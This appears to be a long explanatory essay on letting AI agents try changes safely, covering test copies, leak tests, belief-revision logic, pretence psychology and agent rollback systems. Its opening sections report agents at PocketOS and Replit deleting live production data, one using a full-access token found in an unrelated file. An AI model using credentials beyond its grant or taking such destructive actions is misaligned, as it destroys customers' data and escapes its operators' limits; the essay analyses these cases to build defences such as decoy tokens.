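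PocketOS had probably also taken new bookings on the old backup in the meantime. If so, it had to combine them with the recovered database, just as the cottage company would have to keep its 10:04 booking.

PocketOS had a separate environment for testing, but the agent could get an access token that worked outside it. Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance* describes environments with their own private networks, settings, databases and storage. A program in staging can't reach a production database over the private network. But the agent sent its command to Railway's public management interface, where the token determined what it could do. This live token had leaked into staging and covered the whole account, so the agent was able to use it to make a change outside staging.

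Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every token had full powers and that Railway offered no way to limit those powers by environment or operation. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single project, which users can limit further to one environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

Limiting the token to one environment might not have helped. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. If those services included the live one, the token needed access to production and might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token that could change only web addresses would have prevented the deletion, as would keeping the token off the machine where the agent was working.

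When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the guess was not absurd, because changes to a service apply to a single environment, according to Railway's *Environments*. But Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment, and the delete command refers to the volume. This may explain how a task in staging reached production data, though that is an inference from the documentation.

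The backups did not protect against this command because wiping a volume deletes all its backups, as Railway's *Backups* warns. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too, which is probably the most useful of the repairs because it gives people time to undo a deletion no matter which token the agent finds.

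Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a similar, earlier case from July 2025, in which Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database. The company responded by separating development databases from production ones.

### Testing for leaks

The cottage company can look for leaks by planting marked records, made-up entries it can recognise anywhere. After making a copy, it adds a booking for "Zebedee Quillfeather" to the live database. If the name turns up in the copy, live data is leaking into it. The company also puts a different name in each copy and searches for these names in the other copies and in the live database, job queue, logs, sales reports and outgoing mail. It should search again the next day, because some programs run only at night.

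Replit recommends a similar check to users who aren't sure which database their published app uses. The check is to look in the production database for something they recently created in the live app, such as an order. If it is there, the app writes to that database. Replit's agent can run this check too, but it reads a replica that may lag slightly, so a very recent record may be missing even when the app is using the production database.

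A marked record can reveal only routes that carry records. It won't show that a copy has used up a quota or changed a counter. To find those leaks, the company can compare the state after an abandoned what-if with the state as it would otherwise have been. That is difficult on the live system because customers keep changing it, but the company can do it with two copies:

```
1. Start copies A and B from the same snapshot.
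2. Send the same recorded bookings to both.
3. On A only, run the what-if and roll it back.
4. Compare every observable on the list.
```

The two copies may differ for harmless reasons, such as the times in their logs, so the company should run the test once without the what-if to see which differences appear anyway. Each copy also needs its own queues and stand-ins for outside services, or the copies will affect each other during the test.

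If the agent made a trial booking in A and rolled it back, the bookings tables would match but the sequences wouldn't. A comparison that covered enough of the system would also find traces such as SQLite's leftover counter table and Git's missing merge markers.

Each copy should also have its own credentials, none of which work on the live system. Railway's guide recommends keeping the live payment key in production and using a test key in staging. When Railway duplicates an environment, it leaves out any secrets the user has marked as "sealed". With separate credentials, the live service can reject requests from a copy, and its logs show which copy sent them.

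But issuing new credentials doesn't remove the old ones. PocketOS's agent used a token from an unrelated file, so a test that tried only the credentials meant for staging would have missed the problem. The company should search everything the agent can read, including home directories, old scripts and the command history, and try each credential it finds against the live system. These attempts should be harmless, such as listing volumes or deleting an empty one made for the test. A token that can't list volumes may still be able to delete them, so the company also has to check each token's permissions.

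The company can also leave a decoy token that grants no access but raises an alarm when used. If the alarm goes off during a trial, the agent has tried a credential that nobody gave it, and the company can find out before the agent comes across a real one.

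## Supposing something without believing it

An agent can also try out a change without touching any database, by supposing that somebody has made the change and working out what would follow. It temporarily changes its own beliefs instead. The agent can then go on treating a conclusion as true after it has stopped supposing, just as a test booking made on a copy can end up in the live system.

### Closing an assumption

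Logicians have had an exact rule against this kind of leak since 1934, when Gentzen and Jaśkowski independently published the first systems of natural deduction. A proof in such a system can contain a subproof, which reasons from a temporary assumption. Jaśkowski drew a box around each subproof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) describes. Here is a box about a migration that the cottage company may or may not carry out tonight:

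```
1  If the company migrates, the table will store dates in UTC.
2  If the table stores dates in UTC, the nightly report needs a new query.
   +----------------------------------------------------------
   | 3  The company migrates.                     (assumption)
   | 4  The table will store dates in UTC.        (from 1 and 3)
   | 5  The nightly report needs a new query.     (from 2 and 4)
   +----------------------------------------------------------
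6  If the company migrates, the nightly report needs a new query.
```

The agent already knew lines 1 and 2, and it may use them inside the box. Line 6 closes the assumption and holds whether or not the company migrates. After that, no line inside the box may justify a line outside it. Contamination breaks this rule, because the agent keeps line 4 or 5 as a conclusion when it was entitled only to line 6.

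Boxes can be nested. If the agent also assumes, inside the migration box, that the company will start charging in euros, closing the inner box adds a conditional to the outer box, where it still depends on the assumption of the migration. Similarly, in BranchFS, a branch created from another branch commits to its parent rather than to the original directory.

Sometimes the agent can keep more than a conditional. If an assumption leads to a contradiction, the agent may conclude the assumption is false. If it knows the company will migrate either tonight or next week, and it derives "the report needs a new query" in both boxes, it may keep that line as a plain fact.

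A box adds an assumption without removing any of the agent's beliefs, which causes trouble when the agent already believes the assumption is false. For example, the agent might know that the table uses the old layout and ask what would happen if it used the new one. The box then contains both claims, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. To get a useful answer, the agent has to set aside some of its beliefs first.

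### The Ramsey test

In a passage published in 1931 and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested how to judge a conditional. When two people argue about "if p, then q" and both are unsure whether p is true, they add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. Ramsey thought that someone sure that p is false could only ask what follows from certain laws or hypotheses.

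Robert Stalnaker and others later extended the idea to such cases. In what philosophers now call the Ramsey test, you accept "if p, q" exactly when you would believe q after changing your beliefs as little as possible to include p.

The standard theory of such changes comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents somebody's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that logically follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out its three operations:

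```
expansion     K + p    add p and what follows; remove nothing
contraction   K ÷ p    remove p and whatever implies it; add nothing
revision      K * p    add p; remove enough to stay consistent
```

Revising by p amounts to contracting by not-p and then adding p. The Ramsey test therefore makes a temporary change to the agent's live beliefs, and afterwards the agent has to change them back. The obvious way is to remove p again, but this fails if the agent believed not-p at the start:

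```
Suppose K is consistent and contains not-p,
and p doesn't contradict itself.

1. K * p contains p, because revision adds it.
2. K * p is consistent, so it doesn't contain not-p.
3. (K * p) ÷ p contains nothing that K * p lacks,
   because contraction only removes.
4. So (K * p) ÷ p lacks not-p, and it isn't K.
```

An agent that supposes the table has the new layout, and then drops the supposition, loses what it knew about the layout before and is left with no belief about it.

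The agent could revise by not-p instead, but only if it remembers that it used to believe not-p. Suppose one agent knows the table has the old layout and another has never looked. Once both suppose the new layout, they may have the same beliefs, so neither can tell from those beliefs what it should go back to. A reasoner that supposes things in place needs a record of its old beliefs, for the same reason that a database needs a snapshot or a log.

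The record can be a ranking of possibilities by plausibility instead of a list of sentences. In 1997, Darwiche and Pearl proposed rules for repeated revision. Under one of them, an agent that revises by p and then by not-p ends up as if it had revised only by not-p. If it believed not-p originally, it gets back its original beliefs. The rule works for agents that rank possibilities this way because supposing p doesn't change the ranking of the not-p possibilities, and the agent can recover its original beliefs from that ranking.

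Step 3 of the proof needs a small qualification if conditionals count as beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hotel guest who stops believing that the neighbor in the next room is deaf. The guest now has reason to accept that playing the trumpet at midnight would keep the neighbor awake, so removing one belief has added another. But the added belief is a conditional, and removing a belief would not bring back a plain belief such as not-p in this way.

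### Why a conditional isn't an ordinary belief

The Ramsey test is a rule for accepting conditionals. *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (Gärdenfors, 1986) proves that storing the accepted conditionals with the agent's other beliefs leads to a contradiction when combined with two modest requirements. One is that new information that fits everything the agent believes shouldn't make it give anything up. The other is that supposing something consistent should leave the agent with consistent beliefs. The proof's only other condition is that someone can be undecided between three mutually exclusive possibilities.

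Suppose the booking page is slow, and the cause is the database, the network or the cache, but never two of them at once. Three agents start with the same beliefs:

- Ann learns only that it's the database or the network. She accepts "if it isn't the database, it's the network".
- Ben learns only that it's the database or the cache. He accepts "if it isn't the database, it's the cache".
- Cat learns that it's the database.

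What Ann and Ben learned follows from what Cat learned, so Cat believes everything they believe. If conditionals are ordinary beliefs, she also believes both of their conditionals. By the Ramsey test, when Cat supposes that it isn't the database, she must conclude both that it's the network and that it's the cache, which is impossible.

The suspicious step is Cat inheriting the conditionals. Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* has a good example of why it's wrong. You believe that if there's a storm tomorrow, the old oak will still stand. Then you learn that the oak is full of termites. You don't have to give up any belief about the facts, but you'll probably give up the conditional.

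Philosophers disagree about what to change:

- Isaac Levi kept the test but denied that conditionals are true or false, so they don't belong among the beliefs at all. Leitgeb (2010), in *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality*, works out a similar position, in which conditionals have a role in inference but don't describe anything.
- Lindström lets conditionals be true or false but argues that the same sentence makes a different claim depending on the beliefs of the person who uses it. Ann's conditional then isn't something that Cat can inherit.
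- Some researchers have altered the Ramsey test, though the versions so far have lost much of its appeal.
- Others replace revision with a different operation, *updating*.

Revision takes in new information about an unchanged world, while updating works out what follows when the world changes. Say an agent knows that exactly one of two servers is running. If it learns that the main server is running, it should revise its beliefs and conclude that the backup is off. But if it supposes that somebody switches the main server on, it should update, and conclude nothing about the backup, which may have been running all along. A question about a migration is usually about a change, so an agent that answers it by revision may predict effects that the migration wouldn't have. An agent that updates still needs a record, because it gives up not-p when it supposes p.

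There is no consensus on the theorem, but Levi and Lindström both give an agent a reason not to store "if p, q" as a permanent fact. Line 6 in the box above is safer than most conditionals because it follows strictly from lines 1 and 2 and stays true as long as they do. A conditional that passes the Ramsey test also depends on the agent's other beliefs at the time, as with the oak, so the agent should record what it relied on.

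### Truth maintenance: recording reasons

Two agents who agree on every fact can still answer a hypothetical differently if their reasons differ. In Levi's example, someone believes that a coin was tossed and landed heads, and wonders whether it would have landed heads if tossed. To find out, they remove the belief that it was tossed, which also removes the belief that it landed heads, and then restore the first belief. In the standard theory, restoring a removed belief also restores everything removed with it, so the belief in heads returns, as though the coin couldn't have landed any other way. It doesn't return if the reasoner stores only its basic beliefs and works out the rest from them.

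*Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a system that stores a justification for each belief. A belief can be justified by other beliefs or by the absence of one. For example, an agent may assume the old layout still holds because it has no reason to believe the layout has changed. When a belief changes, the system traces which others depend on it and checks whether they still have support.

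Say the cottage agent has these reasons on record:

```
old layout       because nothing supports "new layout"
week numbers     because old layout
dates in UTC     because new layout
```

When the agent supposes the new layout, the system marks "old layout" and "week numbers" as not believed and "dates in UTC" as believed. When the agent withdraws the supposition, "dates in UTC" loses its only support. "Old layout" is believed again because its reason holds again, and so is "week numbers", which depends on it. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because the system removes a belief and also uses a record of reasons, which includes the reason for believing not-p.

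Doyle's system can also discharge an assumption. It can justify a result by the fact that one belief follows from certain others, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent currently accepts those others.

Its weakness is that it has only one current set of beliefs. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, complained that this makes it very hard to compare two plausible solutions, since the program can look at only one at a time. Switching between them was also awkward, because the only direct way was to declare a contradiction, which the program could never take back. Some programmers saved snapshots of all the beliefs and reasons and restored them later, but then it was hard to use anything learned under one snapshot in another.

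### Assumption labels

De Kleer's alternative was a system that labels every conclusion with the sets of assumptions from which it follows, so the agent never has to adopt or drop an assumption.

Take three decisions that the cottage company hasn't made yet:

```
A   The company migrates to the new layout.
B   The company starts charging in euros.
C   The company keeps its old booking page.
```

The old booking page can't read the new layout, so A and C can't both hold. The system records {A, C} as an inconsistent set, which de Kleer calls a *nogood*. The labels then look like this:

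| Conclusion | Reason | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The table stores dates. | A | {A} |
| Invoices need a new template. | The table stores dates, or B | {A}, {B} |
| Staff need no training. | C | {C} |
| The accountant can do all the work. | Invoices need a new template, and staff need no training | {B, C} |

The system finds the last label by combining each set for the new template with each set for the training. This gives {A, C} and {B, C}, and the system removes {A, C} because it is inconsistent. It would also remove any set that contains another set in the same label, because the smaller set is enough.

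If the agent asks what would happen under A and B, the system looks for labels with a set that fits inside {A, B}. It finds that invoices would need a new template. Whether the accountant could do all the work stays open, because {B, C} doesn't fit inside {A, B} and no recorded reason rules out the accountant doing it all. If the company then rules out the migration, the new template is still needed under B, and the agent doesn't have to work that out again.

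The contradiction between A and C blocks only conclusions that depend on both. The agent can keep reasoning from each separately, whereas Doyle's system would have made it choose between them.

A plain fact has a label containing the empty set, since it follows without any assumptions. An agent contaminates its beliefs when it treats a conclusion labelled {A} as if its label contained the empty set. Ordinary software can check for this just by comparing sets.

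*Hypothetical Reasoning* (Martins and Shapiro, 1986) describes a system in which a person can raise a hypothesis, add its consequences to a store of knowledge, and later discard the hypothesis. The reasoning program can then no longer use anything that depends on it. The system can also move between competing sets of hypotheses and compare their results. In *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, Shapiro (1998) was amazed that people who built such programs and people who studied the logic of belief change almost never cited each other.

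A label can be wrong if the reasons behind it are incomplete. In de Kleer's design, one program does the reasoning and reports each step, and another computes the labels from those reports without interpreting the sentences. If the reasoner uses C, the assumption that the old page stays, without reporting it, the label will omit C and the conclusion will seem to hold more widely than it does. This is a serious worry for a language model, which doesn't report every step of its reasoning to another program.

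Withdrawing a reason is also harder than withdrawing an assumption. If it turns out that the old page can read the new layout, the system has to restore everything it removed because of the clash, which could affect every label. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any reason that might be wrong, so that the agent can reject that assumption without changing the rest.

### What labels cost

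Three independent assumptions allow eight combinations, 20 allow more than a million, and *n* allow 2ⁿ. De Kleer nevertheless thought the system practical with as many as a thousand assumptions. The system doesn't list the combinations, and one small inconsistent set rules out every larger set that contains it. In the example above, ruling out {A, C} also ruled out {A, B, C}.

The labels can still grow very large. Suppose a conclusion needs ten things to be true, and each of them follows from either of two assumptions of its own. Then the label needs a set for every way of choosing one assumption from each pair, which makes 1,024 sets. *CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) calls this label explosion. Its remedy is to let the program treat intermediate conclusions as assumptions, which would shrink the label in this example to a single set of ten. But whenever somebody asks a question, the program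 then has to work out which intermediate conclusions follow from the assumptions in the question before it can answer.

Full labels may not be worth keeping if the agent needs only one answer. Mason (1992), in *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, recalls building a system much like de Kleer's to interpret signals, and "it ran like a snail". It spent most of its time on its dependency records and became fast enough only after a simplification. Keeping full labels would take little computation for the cottage agent, which has a handful of assumptions, but too much for an agent that treated every line of a large program as a separate assumption.

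Similarly, a database can answer a hypothetical query by rewriting the query and leaving the data unchanged, as Griffin and Hull described in 1997. To find how many bookings would cost over £500 if prices rose by 10%, it counts the bookings for which 1.1 times the current price is over £500.

### Copying, undoing and labelling

An agent can also suppose something by copying. It can start a second conversation with the supposition at the top, let the reasoning run there, and bring back only a conditional. The three ways compare like this:

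| | Copying | Undoing | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the supposition is | In a separate set of beliefs | In the agent's own beliefs, for a while | In the label of each conclusion |
| How it ends | The agent discards the copy | The agent restores its old beliefs from a record | There is nothing to restore |
| Comparing two suppositions | Possible, but the agent may have to repeat work | One at a time | Possible, and shared results carry over |
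| Likely mistake | The agent brings back q without "if p" | The record is missing a belief | The label is missing an assumption |

In theory, labels seem best to me for an agent that has to compare several plans, provided that something reliable records the reasons.

An agent can't tell by reasoning alone how long a migration locks the bookings table, though, so it still has to run the migration somewhere and time it. It can then label the measurement with its conditions too, noting that the lock lasts nine seconds if the table is no bigger than it was at 10:00 and nobody is booking.

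## When a supposition is remembered as a fact

Labeling a conclusion as hypothetical protects an agent only while the label stays attached. The agent may note that the lock lasts nine seconds when nobody is booking, then a week later use the nine-second figure as if it always applied. To learn how people avoid this mistake, philosophers and psychologists have often studied children's pretend play.

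### How people keep pretence apart from belief

A child who pretends a banana is a telephone and talks to her father on it doesn't afterwards believe that she spoke to him, or that some bananas are telephones. Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, call this cognitive quarantine and explain it by a separate workspace in the mind. They draw the mind as a set of boxes, each standing for a group of mental states that work in the same way, such as beliefs or desires. The workspace is another box, the Possible World Box, which represents what the world would be like under an assumption that the person needn't believe or want to be true.

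Pretending, on this account, is a lot like working on a copy:

1. The assumption, such as "this banana is a telephone", goes into the Possible World Box.
2. The person's beliefs go in too, except those that clash with the assumption. The filter is the same mechanism that revises beliefs when the person hears surprising news.
3. The person's ordinary powers of inference work out what follows.
4. Another mechanism makes up details that nothing implies, such as who is calling.

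The psychologist Alan Leslie devised a pretend tea party that illustrates the third step. A two-year-old "fills" two toy cups, and the experimenter turns one upside down. When asked for the empty cup, the child points to the overturned one, although both have been empty all along. The second step is harder to explain. Nichols and Stich admit that they have no idea how the filter picks out the beliefs to change, although people manage it all the time.

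The pretender forms an ordinary conditional belief about the contents of the workspace, such as "if there were a burglar in the basement, I would call the police", and has an ordinary desire to behave somewhat like that. The workspace itself doesn't drive action the way beliefs do. One adult in the study, asked to pretend that she had heard a noise in the basement, picked up a real phone and dialled 911, but made sure the call didn't go through.

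Leslie's theory puts pretended content inside something like quotation marks instead of a box. The marks cancel the content's normal consequences. Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, regard the box and the marks as two notations for one idea. They disagree with Leslie about whether a child who joins in somebody else's pretence must understand that the other person is in a mental state of pretending.

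In *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*, Langland-Hassan argues for a more radical rival view, that ordinary beliefs and desires are enough to explain pretence without any special kind of state. On this kind of view, a child with a mud pie believes that *according to the game* the mud is a pie. She doesn't need to quarantine that belief, because it is true.

On the first account, a supposition would be remembered as a fact if it got from the separate workspace into the store of beliefs, while on the second, where it is already an ordinary belief, it would only have to lose the words "according to the game". Whichever account is right about children, a language model's context looks more like the second, because suppositions, plans and observations sit side by side in a single stretch of text, often distinguished only by their wording.

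### Where the separation fails

*On the relation between pretense and belief* (Gendler 2003) distinguishes two features of pretence. *Quarantining* means that pretended events have effects only inside the pretence, so a child who spills pretend tea doesn't expect the real table to be wet. *Mirroring* means that the pretence otherwise follows the rules of the real world, so she does expect the table to be wet in the game. An agent needs mirroring to learn anything about the real system from a what-if, and quarantining to avoid learning things that aren't true.

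In a blog post, *Imagination and delusion*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that imagination is useful only if it unfolds as reality would, and that it does this by using mental machinery built for forming beliefs. It would then be unsurprising if people sometimes believed what they imagined.

Gendler's *Imaginative contagion* (2006) collects cases in which merely imagining something has effects one would expect only from believing or perceiving it. The cases involve visual imagery, imagined movement, emotions about fiction, and social priming, in which a passing thought about a kind of person supposedly changes behaviour. They are mixed evidence of contamination, because somebody can be frightened by a film without believing in the monster, and many well-known social priming results have since failed to replicate.

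Levy describes an experiment by Daniel Wegner that bears more directly on belief. Wegner told people beforehand that the feedback on their performance was fixed in advance, regardless of how well they did. They formed beliefs that matched the feedback anyway. Levy doesn't say how large the effect was, but the result is informative because the warning came before the feedback. *Infectious Imagination*, another blog post, cites studies from the 1950s in which people pretended to hold an opinion opposed to their own and later moved towards it. But they may have changed their minds to make sense of what they had just said, not because they forgot they were pretending.

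Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025) found much less leakage in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, a set of experiments on whether another person's false belief affects someone who knows better. An experimenter buried a ball in a 90-centimetre trough of sand while two people watched, then dug it up and buried it 50 centimetres away. Sometimes one of them was out of the room during the move, and so still believed the ball was in the old place. The other person, who had seen everything, then marked where the ball was.

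The first two experiments had 34 participants each. In both, the marks were about a centimetre closer to the old place when the partner was mistaken than when the partner had seen the move. In the first experiment, the shift appeared in only one of two conditions, and it was no longer significant when the researchers pooled the two conditions.

The third experiment hid the move from its 64 participants as well. They knew only that the ball was somewhere else, so knowledge of its true place could not counteract the partner's belief. If that belief influenced their guesses, the effect should have been larger. Instead, the guesses were on average 31.4 centimetres from the old place when the partner was mistaken and 28.3 when the partner also knew that the ball had moved. This difference was in the opposite direction to the predicted effect and well within chance.

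Samuel and colleagues conclude that adults mostly keep other people's beliefs separate from their own, and that the earlier shifts may have been flukes. The third experiment isn't a strict replication, because it changed the task as well as the number of people, but two other groups using computer versions of the task also found little or no shift. Keeping track of someone else's mistake also differs from supposing something oneself. Still, these results make me doubt that representing a false claim is enough to distort a person's own beliefs.

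How the claim was first stored may matter more. Nichols and Stich report a study by Gopnik and Slaughter in which three- and four-year-olds had almost no trouble remembering what they had pretended, but most of the three-year-olds couldn't say what they had wrongly believed a little earlier. Children know they are pretending while they do it, but people can discover that a belief is wrong only after they have formed it.

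An agent that tries a migration on the live database is in a similar position to the child with the mistaken belief. The agent's note about UTC dates was true when written and became false only with the rollback.

### Deleting the record or keeping it

If an agent's files are rewound but its context is not, the context still describes files and test results that no longer exist. Rewinding the context too removes those descriptions, but the agent may then repeat its mistake.

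In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of each choice. Their system saves the agent's context and working directory every time it calls the model. When the agent decides it is stuck, it gets a list of earlier points, picks one, and writes a note about what went wrong and what to try instead. AgentRewind restores the files and context from that point and adds the note. It takes the earlier replies and results from a log, so no command from before that point runs twice.

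The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, each with five to twelve requirements. Each time the agent submitted its work, it learned only the first requirement it had failed. The researchers then switched off one part of the system at a time. All these runs used GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files restored and note added, but old context kept | 65.9% |
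| Files and context restored, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context restored and note added, but files left as they were | 43.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Keeping the old context lowered performance by 22 percentage points, even though the agent also had the note. *Planarian*, which keeps the conversation and adds a notice of the rollback, may therefore perform somewhat worse than it could. Stale claims probably explain part of the loss, but the old context also gives the model more text to read, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

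Deleting the record without leaving a note was even worse, and worse than never going back. An agent that must keep either the whole record or none of it should apparently keep the whole record. In the worst version, the files had changed but the context described the old ones, the same kind of mismatch that made partial copies confusing.

In one of the tasks, a note helped the agent avoid repeating a destructive mistake. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files without altering any of them. Six of the files were deliberately broken. The agent ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, and the program "repaired" the six files by overwriting them. An agent that couldn't rewind tried to recreate the broken files but never matched the originals. An agent that restarted from scratch got the files back on each of 26 attempts but lost its finished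 repairs to the library. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the catalogue step, with its library repairs intact and a note that the mode it had used destroys files. It then chose the right mode and finished the task.

### Keeping the lesson without the state

AgentRewind lets the model decide what to put in its note. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with stricter rules, called Rollback-Induced Reflection. The agent can request a rollback, but a separate call to the same model reviews the request and may refuse it. The reviewer also checks every few steps in case the agent is stuck and the problem has gone undetected. If it approves a rollback, further calls look for the latest checkpoint from which the agent could avoid the failure, to keep as much good work as possible.

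The system then divides what the agent has into two parts:

```
restored from the checkpoint:
    the environment
    the agent's history up to that point

kept outside the checkpoint:
    goal            what the task requires
    environment     what the agent saw, what it ruled out,
                    and what each action needs
    past attempts   what earlier attempts achieved, and how
    last failure    why the latest attempt failed,
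                    and under what conditions
```

The part kept after the rollback deliberately has no entry for the current state. An entry written during the abandoned attempt, such as "the agent is holding the key", could be false once the agent has rolled back. The restored history already describes the state the agent has returned to, so a second description would be redundant or misleading.

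Observations that depended on an action that was later undone can still be useful, so they need different treatment. Yu and colleagues turn them into historical evidence, which the agent has to check again before relying on it.

The instructions for writing these notes also guard against suppositions by counting only an action that the agent carried out, together with its result, as evidence. If the model only reasoned that a cupboard must be empty, that doesn't go into the memory as a fact. Each explanation of a failure has to include the conditions at the time, since a bare "X does not work" would lead the agent to avoid X altogether on the next attempt. The notes also mustn't claim that something is impossible just because one search failed.

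Yu and colleagues tested the system with three models on household tasks, science experiments and general research questions. For the three models, the average success rate was 3.1, 6.6 and 3.0 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. The 6.6-point gain was with DeepSeek-V3. The best alternative for that model was an agent with no means of recovery, so the other recovery methods had made it perform worse.

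To isolate the memory, they ran the science tasks with rollback but without showing the notes to the agent, and with notes but no rollback. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | Neither | Rollback only | Notes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 74.2 | 75.6 | 79.7 |

Adding notes to rollback helped all three models, though the weakest gained only about three tasks out of 271. Omitting the notes did much less harm than in AgentRewind's tests, where it eliminated the benefit of rewinding. The tasks and models were different, however, and nobody has compared the two systems directly. None of these runs tested notes that included the current state, so although there are good arguments for leaving it out, the effect of doing so has not been measured.

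### A wrong lesson that survived nine rollbacks

The notes themselves can cause contamination. In one failed run, DeepSeek-V3 had to put a clean cloth on a countertop in a simulated bathroom. It picked up a hand towel first, and the simulated agent can hold only one thing, so when it later tried to take the cloth, the simulator returned "Nothing happens." The simulator returns the same message for any action that can't work, and the model wrongly concluded that the cloth couldn't be picked up.

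That was true only while the agent held the towel, but the memory didn't include this condition. The first few rollbacks returned to points where the agent already held the towel, so it still couldn't take the cloth, and the new notes contained the same mistake in slightly different words. The fourth rollback returned the agent to the beginning, with empty hands. But by then several notes ruled out the cloth, and the agent went straight back to the towel. It ran out of time after nine rollbacks and 100 steps.

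The instructions had told the model to record the conditions of every failure, but it couldn't record a condition it hadn't noticed, just as de Kleer's system can't label a conclusion with an assumption that the reasoner never reports. A stronger model might have guessed that its hands were full. It is more dependable to treat every "this can't be done" as out of date after a rollback and try the action again, if trying takes little effort and does no harm. Here, one attempt with empty hands would probably have been enough to correct the mistake.

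An agent can also keep a wrong lesson after a later attempt succeeds. In a science task, the agent tried to pick up a battery from the wrong room and got an error that seemed to be about the command's wording. The notes listed the wording as the cause. The rollback happened to put the agent back in the right room, where the identical command worked, but the mistaken note stayed in memory.

### What to keep from the cottage trial

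Suppose the cottage agent has rolled back its live migration with the reverse script, so the 10:04 booking is safe in the old layout. It should go through what it wrote during the trial and ask of each line whether the rollback changed it:

| Written during the trial | Kept after the rollback |
|---|---|
| The bookings table stores dates in UTC. | During the trial, the new layout stored dates in UTC. Check the table before writing a query. |
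| The page of free weeks takes 20 seconds to load. | With the new layout and several people searching at once, the page took 20 seconds. |
| An extra index would fix the page. | Nobody has tried an extra index. |
| A customer booked Rose Cottage at 10:04. | The same, once the agent has found the booking in the old layout. |
| The site emailed that customer a confirmation. | The same. The rollback didn't recall the email. |

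A system can easily lose the last line when it rewinds the context. Yu and colleagues point out that their rollback can't retract an email, but their system's memory has no field reserved for emails already sent. The company therefore still needs a separate record of external effects.

The agent has to write the other notes before it restores its context, because restoring removes the record they are based on. Both systems follow this order. Their experiments end with the task, but the cottage agent may reread its notes file months later, after somebody has permanently migrated the database. Each note should therefore include its date and, where possible, the query that would check it.

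## What-ifs about the agent's own choices

To make a choice or learn from one, an agent has to consider actions it doesn't take. After a trial, the cottage agent can record what happened when it migrated the database at 10:00, but not what would have happened if it had waited until 3:00 in the morning.

These what-ifs are harder than the ones about the database. The agent is outside the database, so it reasons the same way whichever table layout it tries, but a what-if about its own choice varies the agent that is doing the reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, contrasts a person playing a video game with a person living inside the world they want to change. The player can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into results, but the person inside the world has no such function, because their choice is itself a fact about that world.

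### A choice already made

Suppose the booking site went down on Saturday while the agent was running two servers, and the engineer asks whether a third would have prevented the outage. Nobody recorded the load, but suppose it was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The site fails if the load exceeds 30 times the number of servers, so it fails above 60 with two servers and above 90 with three.

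Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, answers such questions with a causal model, a set of equations that show how each thing depends on others. Hidden background facts, such as U, enter the equations from outside. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the hidden facts from what happened. The site failed with two servers, so U was somewhere between 60 and 100.
2. **Action.** In an edited copy of the model, replace the equation for the number of servers with "servers = 3".
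3. **Prediction.** Work out the result from the edited model and the inferred facts. Three servers fail only if U is above 90.

```
with the three steps:    P(U > 90, given U > 60) = 10/40  = 25%
fresh simulation:        P(U > 90)               = 10/100 = 10%
```

A third server would therefore have had a 75% chance of preventing the outage. A fresh simulation overstates that chance, because 60% of the simulated Saturdays are so quiet that two servers would have been enough.

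The two figures are consistent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the answers for individual cases should average to the answer for the whole population. A two-server setup fails 40% of the time, and a three-server setup would fail in a quarter of those cases, or 10% of the time overall. The engineer should use 25% for last Saturday and 10% for a future Saturday whose load doesn't depend on last Saturday's.

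The gap can be much wider. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives an example in which a fire needs both oxygen and a struck match. A fair coin flip determines whether the room has oxygen, and somebody strikes a match if and only if it does. In this case, there is no fire. In a fresh simulation, striking a match starts a fire half the time. But the absence of a fire shows that this room had no oxygen, so a match couldn't have started one.

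In the edited copy, the agent has to keep the rule for when servers fail and the hidden facts that its choice didn't affect, such as Saturday's load. It has to change the number of servers and recompute everything that depends on that number. It must not carry over the outage, even though it used the outage to infer the load. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences about Kennedy's assassination. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, somebody else did, because they take Kennedy's death as given. Few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, somebody else would have, because that sentence leaves open whether Kennedy would have died.

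The agent should also keep the reasons for its choice unchanged in the copy. Suppose it runs three servers whenever the company sends out a newsletter. If it imagines a third server by imagining a newsletter, it also imagines the extra visitors, and the third server looks less useful than it would have been without them. Replacing the equation that sets the number of servers avoids this, because the number no longer depends on the newsletter.

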